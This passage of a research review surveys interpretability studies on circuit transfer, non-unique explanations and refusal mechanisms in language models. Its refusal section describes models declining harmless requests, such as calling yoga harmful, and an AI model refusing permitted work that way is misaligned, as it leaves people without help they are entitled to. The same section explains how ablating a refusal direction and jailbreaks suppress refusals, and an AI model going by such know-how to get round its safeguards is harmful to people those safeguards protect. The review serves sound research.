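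The universal core does the task poorly on its own, recovering only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. But a looser core, made of connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions, closes at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest. One explanation is that the model has several usable routes and ACDC keeps a different selection of them each time. Few connections would then appear in every circuit, even though each circuit has enough connections to copy the word.

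In another test, which did not depend on the circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did no better. But they made these replacements in late layers, probably after much of the copying had happened. The result shows that the copied word ends up in the same format for every band, but it is weaker evidence that the earlier steps are the same.

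A result of "no difference" means little unless the tests could have found one. The positive control used small transformers trained on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of each prompt indicated which rule applied. Under one rule the model copies a word from the prompt, and under the other it ignores the prompt and gives an answer from a memorized table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorized answers on MLP layers. The same procedure gave a Jaccard index of 0.79 for circuits of the same rule and 0.21 for circuits of different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06.

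The control shows that the tests can detect a difference as large as the one between copying and memory. It doesn't show that they would detect the much smaller difference there would be between two ways of copying. The main experiment found a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points for the band that the added connections came from. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to resample ablation, because the advantage disappears when they ablate with zeros. But in the three largest models, zero ablation reduces accuracy almost to nothing, which leaves little room for an advantage to show.

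They repeated the main transfer tests on subject-verb agreement and got similar results. Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99 for the bands they could match by word length.

### Testing whole components

These comparisons depend on keeping only the connections that ACDC selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. If a head's only selected connection is to one later head, these studies also keep its connections to all the other later components.

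In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core's accuracy is about 0.12 with only its own connections and about 0.97 with all the outgoing connections of its components, an increase of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the increase is 22 points. A researcher who tested whole components would conclude that the universal core is nearly sufficient, even though most of the accuracy comes from connections outside it. Testing whole components also makes circuits with different connections look more alike than they are, because it restores many of the connections that differ between them.

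### Families of IOI prompts

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging over prompts by tracing a circuit for one prompt at a time. Its method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly raise the right answer's logit. For each attention head involved, it looks for what makes the head attend where it does. It splits the output of each earlier component into parts along the directions that the head responds to, and removes the most influential parts until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed parts, which the paper calls signals, become the circuit's connections, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them.

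In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits form two families, depending on which name comes first. One family covers prompts where the repeated name comes first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", and the other covers prompts where "Mary" comes first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits are grouped by the wording of the template instead.

Head 9.9, one of the name movers, appears in both of GPT-2 small's families but receives different signals in each. When "Mary" is the second name, several earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". That signal doesn't help when "Mary" comes first, and the head then relies on more general signals about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues call these automated descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive.

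The ACC++ study did not test whether one family's circuit works on the other family's prompts, but Rai and colleagues did, using their own circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for prompts with "Mary" first scores 0.52 on prompts with the opposite order, while that order's own circuit scores 0.85. In the other direction, the corresponding scores are 0.55 and 0.59, a difference within the noise. The prompts that ACC++ splits into two families therefore show one-way transfer in Rai and colleagues' study.

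### Whether the findings conflict

The two main results are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but not what the model had to do with them. Rai and colleagues found the clearest failures when the changes could plausibly require different processing, such as recalling the first item of a list instead of the last. The results agree where the two studies' tasks are most alike. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred both ways.

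The more serious disagreement is about method. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits of the same size as the ACDC circuits recovered at most about 15% of the model's accuracy on their copying task, except in the smallest model. Because a circuit can have a good logit difference and still give the wrong answer, the EAP-IG circuits in the other study may also be incomplete. If so, some of their failures to transfer could reflect missing connections rather than different mechanisms.

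This probably does not explain why the circuits fail to transfer between names and letters. Rai and colleagues repeated that test in GPT-2 small with a method that ablates each connection directly. The names circuit scored 0.62 on letters, compared with 0.90 for the letters circuit, and the letters circuit scored 0.65 on names, compared with 0.94 for the names circuit. The evidence for two mechanisms is better for this pair than for most of the others.

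### What overlap and transfer can show

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the most extreme example of circuits that perform the same task but differ in structure. They searched GPT-2 for two IOI circuits, with a penalty for reusing connections. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. When every connection outside a circuit is set to zero, that circuit still always scores the right name above the wrong one. Both searches used the same prompts, so the task can't explain the difference between the circuits.

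This does not show that GPT-2 normally runs two separate mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed only the smaller circuit, about 93% of the larger one remained, yet accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance level. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with the larger circuit when the smaller one is missing.

Shared structure is also an unreliable guide to whether two sets of prompts use the same mechanism. Head 9.9 belongs to both IOI families but receives different signals in each. Franco and colleagues also found that a multilingual model uses many of the same components for IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between them are specific to a language. For this reason, *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) separates the question of which units two tasks share from the question of whether a state produced by one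 task's circuit has the right effect in the other.

Transfer tests address the second question more directly, but their results also have several possible explanations. The table lists some of them for two prompt sets, i and j, where A and B are routes through the model.

| What the model needs and what the search finds | Connections shared | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Either route is enough for any prompt; the search keeps A for i and B for j | None | Both ways |
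| Set i needs A and set j needs B; the search finds each | None | Neither way |
| Set i needs A and B, and set j needs only A; the search finds exactly these | Some | From i to j only |
| Both sets need A and B; the search misses B on set j | Some | From i to j only* |
| Set i needs A and set j needs B; the search keeps both routes for both sets | All | Both ways |

*Here the circuit from j also scores poorly on its own prompts.

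Circuits that share no connections can transfer perfectly or not at all, so a lack of overlap doesn't show whether there are two mechanisms. Transfer in both directions doesn't show this either, because each circuit may contain both routes, as the mixture of addition and entity binding did.

When transfer works in only one direction, one circuit is sufficient for both sets of prompts and the other is not. One mechanism may include the other, or the search for one circuit may have missed components. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the entity-binding circuit for comma-separated lists scores 1.07 on period-separated lists. The period circuit scores 0.53 on comma-separated lists and 0.45 on its own prompts, so it seems more likely that the period circuit is incomplete than that the model uses a richer mechanism for commas.

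Circuit size can produce the same pattern. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words are 92.1% accurate on prompts with more common words, but circuits for more common words are only 71.7% accurate on prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the rare-word circuits being larger. In subject-verb agreement, rare words did not consistently produce larger circuits, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

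The shortfall formula never penalizes a circuit for exceeding the full model's score. In Qwen, the circuit for recalling the last of eight items scores 1.22 on prompts about the first item, while the circuit for recalling the first item scores 0.80 on them. This counts as successful transfer, although 1.22 is slightly further than 0.80 from the full model's score of 1.

### Lumping, splitting and tolerance

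Lumping means treating two cases as instances of one mechanism, and splitting means treating them as two. These experiments fit well with Craver's view that convention plays a part in such decisions. Once the researchers have fixed the circuits, prompts and measure, the shortfalls are facts about the model, but someone still has to decide how large a shortfall justifies splitting.

Seven pairs fail in both directions, but only four would if a failure also had to be at least 10 points in each direction. Only one would remain at 15 points, and none at 20. The size of the shortfall varies even more among the one-way pairs. For addition, no shortfall is larger than about 3 points, but two pairs still count as one-way because the noise floors are so low. In Qwen, the circuit for the first item of a list falls 66 points short on the last item, and this pair also counts as one-way.

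A tolerance may not divide the prompts into definite groups. Llama's eight entity-binding circuits recall the items in the first to the eighth position. If two positions share a mechanism when neither shortfall is above 12 points, then every pair of neighboring positions shares one, since the largest shortfall between neighbors is about 10 points. But the first and eighth positions do not, because their shortfalls are 39 and 18 points. Sharing a mechanism in this sense is therefore not transitive, and any line between two groups of positions would separate neighbors that pass the test.

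The same holds for the small advantage that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for a band's own connections. The advantage was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points and statistically significant in all five models, so a researcher with a tolerance of 1 point would split the bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues lump them together because the shared benefit is much larger.

Rules for building a circuit also involve a tolerance, and with a stricter one, the examples of a task seem to have less in common. For heads and layers, Li and Subramani found an 88.6% overlap between single examples' circuits and the task's circuit when they included any unit that was important for at least half of the examples. When they required a unit to be important for every example, the average overlap was 38.5%. For individual neurons, the overlap was close to zero once they required 85% of examples.

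The right tolerance depends on how the result will be used. In Llama, the circuit for the first item recovers only 0.52 of the model's behavior on the eighth, so an engineer who wanted to change how the model recalls every item could not rely on that circuit. Someone who wanted a general outline of how the model matches objects to boxes might reasonably treat recall at all eight positions as one mechanism.

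## What remains open once the behavior is fixed

Two analysts may report different circuits for the same model because they defined the behavior differently, in which case both may be right. They may also disagree after using the same prompts, comparison case and output measure, because several circuits satisfy that definition equally well. Stating the definition more carefully will not resolve this second kind of disagreement.

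*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after an experiment in which a brain scanner seemed to detect responses in a dead fish, treats ties between explanations as a statistical problem. It defines an explanation as a simplified model of the network, used to answer a chosen set of questions. Once a researcher has fixed the questions, the kinds of explanation to consider and a way to score errors, finding the best explanation is an "objective inference problem". Several explanations may still score equally well, in which case the explanation is not identifiable.

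The paper's smallest example is a network with one input, 0 or 1, and two units, A and B, that each copy the input. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit is the set of units we keep, with any others set to 0.

| Units kept | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the full network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
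| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we ask only what the network outputs for each input, A alone, B alone and the pair are all perfect circuits. Preferring small circuits rules out the pair but leaves A tied with B, and because the two units are exactly alike, no sensible preference would favor one over the other. If we also ask what the network outputs when a unit is forced to 1, only the circuit with both units always matches the full network. Adding questions can reduce the set of perfect explanations but never adds any to it.

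Whether the extra questions are worth asking depends on the purpose. "Either unit is enough" is a complete answer for someone who wants to know what can produce the output, but someone who wants to disable the behavior has to know about both units. In a large network, it is also hard to know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate mechanisms.

### Counting explanations in small networks

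To see how common such ties are, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate. Their main example computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

They searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they ran every subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted and kept the ones that still computed XOR perfectly. In each of these, they tried to read every neuron as a logic gate. They looked for a cutoff that divided the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, and checked that these values followed from the 0s and 1s of the neurons feeding into it.

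Starting from algorithms, they wrote down formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the result of each intermediate step. To test a match, they copied the neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, did the same with the corresponding step of the formula, and compared the network's output with the formula's. They counted a match as perfect if the two outputs agreed for every pair of inputs. They tried only two formulas on the main example, but on a second network of the same size they tried all 56 that such a network could implement under their assumptions.

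| | Main example | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Consistent readings of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tried | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas with a perfect match | 2 | 4 |
| Perfect matches, counting each location separately | 159 | 12 |

The average circuit in the main example therefore had about 536 readings. But the explanations are less different than one would think from this count. One neuron in the second network can be read as NAND (false only when both inputs are true) if the cutoff is low, and as NOR (true only when both are false) if it is higher. Its activation must fall as more inputs become true, so both readings describe the same three-level signal. The choice between them arises because someone has to fit three levels into two values, as with the plankton that computes AND or OR.

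The four matching formulas also form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair use the same neurons but swap true and false at the intermediate steps. For inputs p and q, one pair is "(p or q) and not (p and q)" and "not ((p and q) or not (p or q))". If each pair counts as one formula, only two remain, and the longer one computes XOR and then checks again that at least one input is true. Some of the variety is real, though, because either of two neurons can hold the step "p or q" in the shorter formula, much as either A or B could carry the input in the smaller example.

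The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, even though Méloux and colleagues searched only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so the toy results do not show how many explanations to expect in them.

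Interpretations of a circuit, at least, are never entirely unique at any size. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that changing the level of abstraction produces others. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether non-uniqueness matters, since someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. They doubt that simplicity could select a single explanation, because one that needs one more neuron than its rival may still be better.

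### Alternative neuron groups in language models

Researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons, though they cannot enumerate every circuit in a language model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. Qwen3-32B was too large for the available hardware, so Yavuz selected new groups of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters instead of testing Goodfire's 18.

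Each question required two steps. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations at the last token with their values on the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counted as flipped if the logit of "Simba" rose above that of "Scar". Across the three models, this flipped the answer to 28 of 32 questions, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

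Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the right answer originally led by a small margin. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because the cutoff of 4 came from one model's results.

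Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. The neurons' effects were close to additive, so suppose each of the 12 lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the lead is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, so any two sets must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, and only the starting lead differs. A researcher who measured how far the lead fell, rather than whether the answer flipped, might see no difference between confident and unsure answers.

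Two disjoint subsets may also work differently. Replacing the group's activations with values from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the right answer's lead, so some subsets may flip the answer by disrupting "Scar" rather than by supplying "Simba".

In another of Yavuz's experiments, the definition caused a disagreement, as it did over the X-Proportion connection that carries only position. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the model's lead on multiple-choice questions about capital cities by 27%, but replacing their activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The model depends on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, but there is no sign that it carries information about a particular capital.

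### Varying every choice at once

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much a circuit study's conclusions change when many choices vary together. The study used IOI in GPT-2 small and took every setting from a published implementation. It combined six ways of scoring connections (a seventh crashed), seven ablation methods, four kinds of corrupted prompt, two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts. Because some ablation methods do not use a corrupted prompt, this gave 1,320 searches. Each search ranked the model's connections, and Mahale then used four output measures and three thresholds to decide how many to keep. Of the resulting 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

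A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The claim named the part of the model where the circuit was concentrated (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there were nine possible claims. If n_c of the N combinations give claim c, the share of pairs that disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

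F was 73.2%, and it would have been about 89% if all nine claims had been equally common. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in the early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the combinations. The second most common, a sparse circuit in the late layers, accounted for 28.5%. Mahale then held one choice fixed at a time.

| Choice held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
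| Output measure | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Way of scoring connections | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The output measure had the largest effect on the claims but accounted for under 1% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the pairing of ablation method with corrupted prompt accounted for 79%. Mahale does not explain this contrast, but the rejected circuits are a likely reason. If one ablation method always gave small circuits and another always gave large ones, the ablation method would explain all the variation in size and the measure would explain none. But if one measure also rejected nearly all the small circuits and another rejected nearly all the large ones, an analyst who used only one measure would see almost only circuits of one size, and these tend to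 yield the same claim. Fixing the ablation method alone has less effect on the claims in Mahale's data, probably because circuit size depends on the method's pairing with the corrupted prompt, which still varies.

Size also accounts for much of the disagreement about layers. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, while 2,692 had 5,000 or more, and all of those large circuits led to the same claim. Among circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs disagreed, or about 45% excluding the large circuits. Among random circuits of the same sizes, 42.3% of pairs disagreed overall, so the searches find something stable.

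The 73.2% also mixes the two sources of disagreement. One is that analysts define the behavior differently when they choose different output measures, corrupted prompts or prompt variants. The other is that analysts who share a definition can still score connections differently or happen to sample different prompts. Holding one choice fixed at a time does not show how much analysts would still disagree if they shared the whole definition.

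The result comes from one small model and one task. The rejection rate was 0.3% for combinations using comprehensiveness, which measures the harm from removing the circuit, and 77.9% for those using sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the circuits instead of the planned 25%. As of August 2026, Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

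### Whether the circuits are interchangeable

The conflicting claims may describe circuits that all do the same thing, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia models. The median pair of Mahale's circuits shared only 4% of its connections, but that doesn't rule this out, because overlap can be small even when one circuit contains the other. If a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside one of 10,000, the pair shares only 0.1% of its connections.

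Mahale therefore compared which prompts each pair of circuits got right. Two circuits agree on a prompt if both are right or both are wrong, and on average they agreed on 60% of prompts. Some of that agreement is chance. Cohen's kappa, which *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) uses to compare vision models, corrects for it:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), with P_e = P_i P_j + (1 − P_i)(1 − P_j).

Here P_o is the observed agreement, and P_i and P_j are the two circuits' accuracies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, which Mahale takes as evidence that they are not functionally interchangeable.

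That is true of the 7,561 circuits as a whole, but it does not show that the circuits that work use different mechanisms. Circuits at the low end of the size range had an average accuracy of 0.51, about what guessing between two names would give. Circuits that barely do the task will get different prompts right, whatever the full model does. By contrast, all of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy, except in the smallest model.

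Kappa can also be low for circuits that agree on almost all prompts. Average accuracy reached as high as 0.95. If two circuits are each wrong on a different 5% of prompts, they agree on 90% of prompts, but chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. The rare errors might come from disruption caused by the ablation rather than from a different way of finding the name. A better test would take only the accurate circuits and check whether the connections that distinguish them help equally on the same prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for words of different frequencies.

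### Circuit evidence under the EU AI Act

Mahale wrote the claims with the EU AI Act in mind. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation, which under *Annex IV* must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs. The annex does not mention circuits or any other interpretability method, and a provider could describe a system's general logic through its design, training and testing. Mahale's result therefore concerns companies that choose to file circuit evidence, and it does not show that they cannot comply with the Act.

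There is still time to set standards for such evidence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amendment cites delays in preparing technical standards for high-risk systems.

Mahale proposes that a provider list the defensible settings, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into claims. A claim would be acceptable at tolerance α if the most common claim accounts for at least 1 − α of the combinations of settings. The loosest tolerance Mahale considered would require a share of at least 80%, but the share for IOI was 41.1%. One advantage of the rule is that a regulator does not have to decide which settings are correct.

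But claims can agree without being accurate. In Mahale's own comparison, random circuits with 1,000 or more connections always gave the same claim, so they would pass the test perfectly. A provider could also pass by listing only a few settings or by making the claims vague. The protocol requires results broken down by circuit size, which would expose some of these problems, but a regulator would also need to know how often random circuits give the same claim.

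A provider could instead file the result of a particular intervention. The claim "GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object in its late layers" depends on unstated choices. If the filing reports how much the logit difference falls on a specified set of prompts when a specified average replaces the output of head 9.9, a second analyst can rerun the intervention and should get the same number. But this result provides much less information about the system, so the provider would still have to argue that it is relevant to the system's general logic.

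## Refusal: judging harm, declining and the words of declining

Unlike the right answer in IOI, refusal has no single token that expresses it, and the word can mean several things. It can mean an opening phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", or any answer that withholds the requested help, whatever its wording. It can also mean an internal state that determines, before the model produces any words, that it will not comply. Some researchers also use it for the judgment that a request is harmful.

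When someone asks a chat model for help with a serious crime, all four usually occur together, so a researcher who uses only such requests can't tell which of them a mechanism explains. In less typical cases, some occur without the others. A model may apologize and then give the instructions anyway, or give general background and leave out the details. It may fail to find a phone number because the person does not exist, which is inability rather than disapproval. It may decline to translate an alarming sentence, although the translation would harm nobody. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which studies requests for help in getting around unjust or absurd rules, separates refusals that mention a harm independent of the rule from refusals that cite only the rule.

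### How scoring methods label the hard cases

Phrase matching counts a reply as a refusal if it contains an expression from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Harm scoring uses a second model to classify the reply as safe or unsafe. The table shows how the two methods classify some typical replies.

| Request and reply | Phrase matching | Harm scoring | Does the reply withhold help? |
|---|---|---|---|
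| Harmful; "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" | Refusal | Safe | Yes |
| Harmful; an apology, then usable instructions | Refusal | Unsafe | No |
| Harmful; a change of subject, with no stock phrase | Not a refusal | Safe | Yes |
| Harmful; background without usable details | Depends on the wording | Usually safe | In part |
| Unanswerable; "I'm unable to find that person" | Refusal | Safe | There is none to give |
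| Harmless; "I can't help with that" | Refusal | Safe | Yes |
| Harmless; an ordinary answer | Not a refusal | Safe | No |

Harm scoring gives the last two replies the same label, so it cannot detect refusals of harmless requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used the harm classifier Llama Guard 3 for harmful prompts and phrase matching for harmless ones, so their two headline rates use different definitions of refusal.

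The phrase lists used to detect refusals also vary. The list in *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) includes "I must emphasize" and "It is not accurate", so a reply that corrects a mistaken premise and then helps can count as a full refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) checked its phrase patterns against human labels. The patterns matched the majority label 80% of the time and flagged more refusals than people did.

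*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Llama Guard, a harm classifier, often flagged nonsensical replies as unsafe, and that phrase matching counted them as compliance. An intervention that only garbled a model's language could therefore seem to remove its refusals. A classifier from the HarmBench test suite, instructed to filter out irrelevant text, was more accurate.

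Many recent studies give a language model written rules for labeling replies. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a disclaimer followed by the requested content counts as compliance, and an on-topic reply without usable details counts as refusal. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts "I cannot help, but here are general principles" as compliance only if the principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) sends only mixed replies to a judge. In one such reply, a model declined to write a mocking tweet but offered to write a respectful one, and the judge labeled this a refusal. These rules treat refusal as withholding the help requested. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the judge itself refused to label 34 of the 800 replies, and a human author then labeled them.

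None of these methods measures whether the model judged a request to be harmful. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) records a reply's stated reason separately from the phrase that signals the refusal. But the stated reason is also output text and may not match what caused the refusal. Replies often state no reason, because models tend to refuse in one short sentence, as *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) found.

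### The single direction of 2024

In the best-known study of refusal, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked at activations instead. In each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found a direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers called it the refusal direction and concluded that a one-dimensional subspace mediates refusal.

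They scored replies by both phrase matching and harm, so they could tell whether a reply without refusal phrases was actually harmful. The problem lies in the comparison that produced the direction. Suppose that harmfulness shifts a model's average activation by a vector h, and that declining shifts it by a vector r. If the model refuses a share p of the harmful prompts and a share q of the harmless ones, then

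μ(harmful) − μ(harmless) = h + (p − q)r,

where μ is the average activation. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so p is close to 1, q is close to 0, and the difference is close to h + r. Adding more prompts of the same kind makes the estimate of this sum more precise but cannot separate its parts. The difference also includes anything else that distinguishes the two sets, such as topic or style.

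The interventions do not separate h from r either. If recognizing harm normally leads a model to decline, adding h alone would also cause refusals. In one of Arditi and colleagues' examples, Gemma 7B was asked to list three health benefits of yoga. With the direction added, it declined and called yoga "potentially harmful". The model may have treated the request as harmful, or the direction may have triggered only the wording of a refusal, which the model then completed with a typical reason.

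### Prompts that pull harm and refusal apart

To separate the two vectors, a researcher needs harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. For example, subtracting the activations for answered harmful requests from those for refused harmful ones leaves r without h. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds of request. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that chat software adds after the instruction. They then checked whether the activations for each unusual case were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for answered harmless ones.

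| Unusual case | Closer to, at the end of the instruction | Closer to, at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answers | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request that the model refuses | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations tend to group at the end of the instruction by whether the request is harmful, and a few tokens later by whether the model is about to refuse.

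Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests made models refuse them, so the researchers could not distinguish the two directions by refusal rates. They therefore added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm.

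The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but the "No" answers are ambiguous because a direction that promotes negative words would produce "No" whatever the model's judgment was. In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not declining to answer. One of the paper's authors replied that the direction may work in a "more shallow" way, by producing refusal tokens directly, and that it is still an open question whether models represent declining as such. If so, the refusal direction may have more to do with the words of declining than with the decision to decline.

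Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training, give further evidence that the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate. Some suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2, and it was 75% accurate on persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

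### How far apart the two directions are

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. *HARC* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions changes from layer to layer in Llama-3.1-8B, so no single value describes how closely they align, even in one model.

The measured similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on how the researcher computes each one. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows this with the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. The cosine was 0.16 between harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at a later point. With standardized activations, it was 0.977 when both directions came from the end of the instruction and from overlapping sets of prompts, a result Reblitz-Richardson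 considers close to tautological, and 0.49 in the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. A reader could conclude from the first figure that harm and refusal are nearly unrelated in GPT-OSS, or from the second that they are the same thing.

Two directions at right angles can still be causally connected, since a later layer may respond to one by writing the other. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also tested what refusal depends on by swapping activations between matched pairs of requests with opposite moral verdicts. The swaps were restricted either to the harm direction or to a broader set of directions for moral content. The table shows the share of the effect of swapping the full activations that each restricted swap reproduced.

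| Model | Effect on refusal, harm direction only | Effect on refusal, broad moral content | Effect on moral judgment, broad moral content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Whether refusal depends on harm alone varies by model. In OLMo, broader moral content affects the model's moral judgments but adds nothing to the effect of harm on refusal. In Llama, refusal depends on moral content well beyond harm. Qwen is somewhere between the two, but 19 pairs were too few to say where. The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational, and it suggests that refusal depends on harm.

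The OLMo result is less certain than the table suggests. With 42 pairs, the 95% interval for the paper's direct comparison of the effects on judgment and refusal included zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test. But removing the refusal direction had different side effects in the two models. It changed OLMo's score on moral judgments by only 0.02, so it seems to remove only declining in that model, while it lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60.

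Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, computed separate harm and refusal directions in Sarvam-30B, a model that works in English and the major Indian languages. They took the harm direction from harmful and harmless prompts, and the refusal direction from replies that refused and replies that complied. With six languages pooled, the cosine between the two directions was at most 0.10 at every layer. Within single languages, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.15 at the layer where they compared harm across languages. The harm directions of different languages had cosines of about 0.9 or higher with one another.

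Harm still affected refusal in this model. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction repeatedly as the model wrote, it refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously complied with, and only 4% of harmless ones. Adding the refusal direction worked in at most one of five trials. The direction that distinguishes refusals from compliance was therefore poor at producing refusals. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar mismatch between detecting and steering.

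### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including replies to incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

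Steering along any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often models refused, though the wording of the refusals differed. The direction for incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion, and the one for questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human. Joad and colleagues compare steering to a single control knob. However, at the strengths they report in detail, most directions made the models refuse over 90% of both harmful and harmless prompts, so differences in their effect on refusal rates would be hard to detect. At lower strengths, the directions for refusals unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually.

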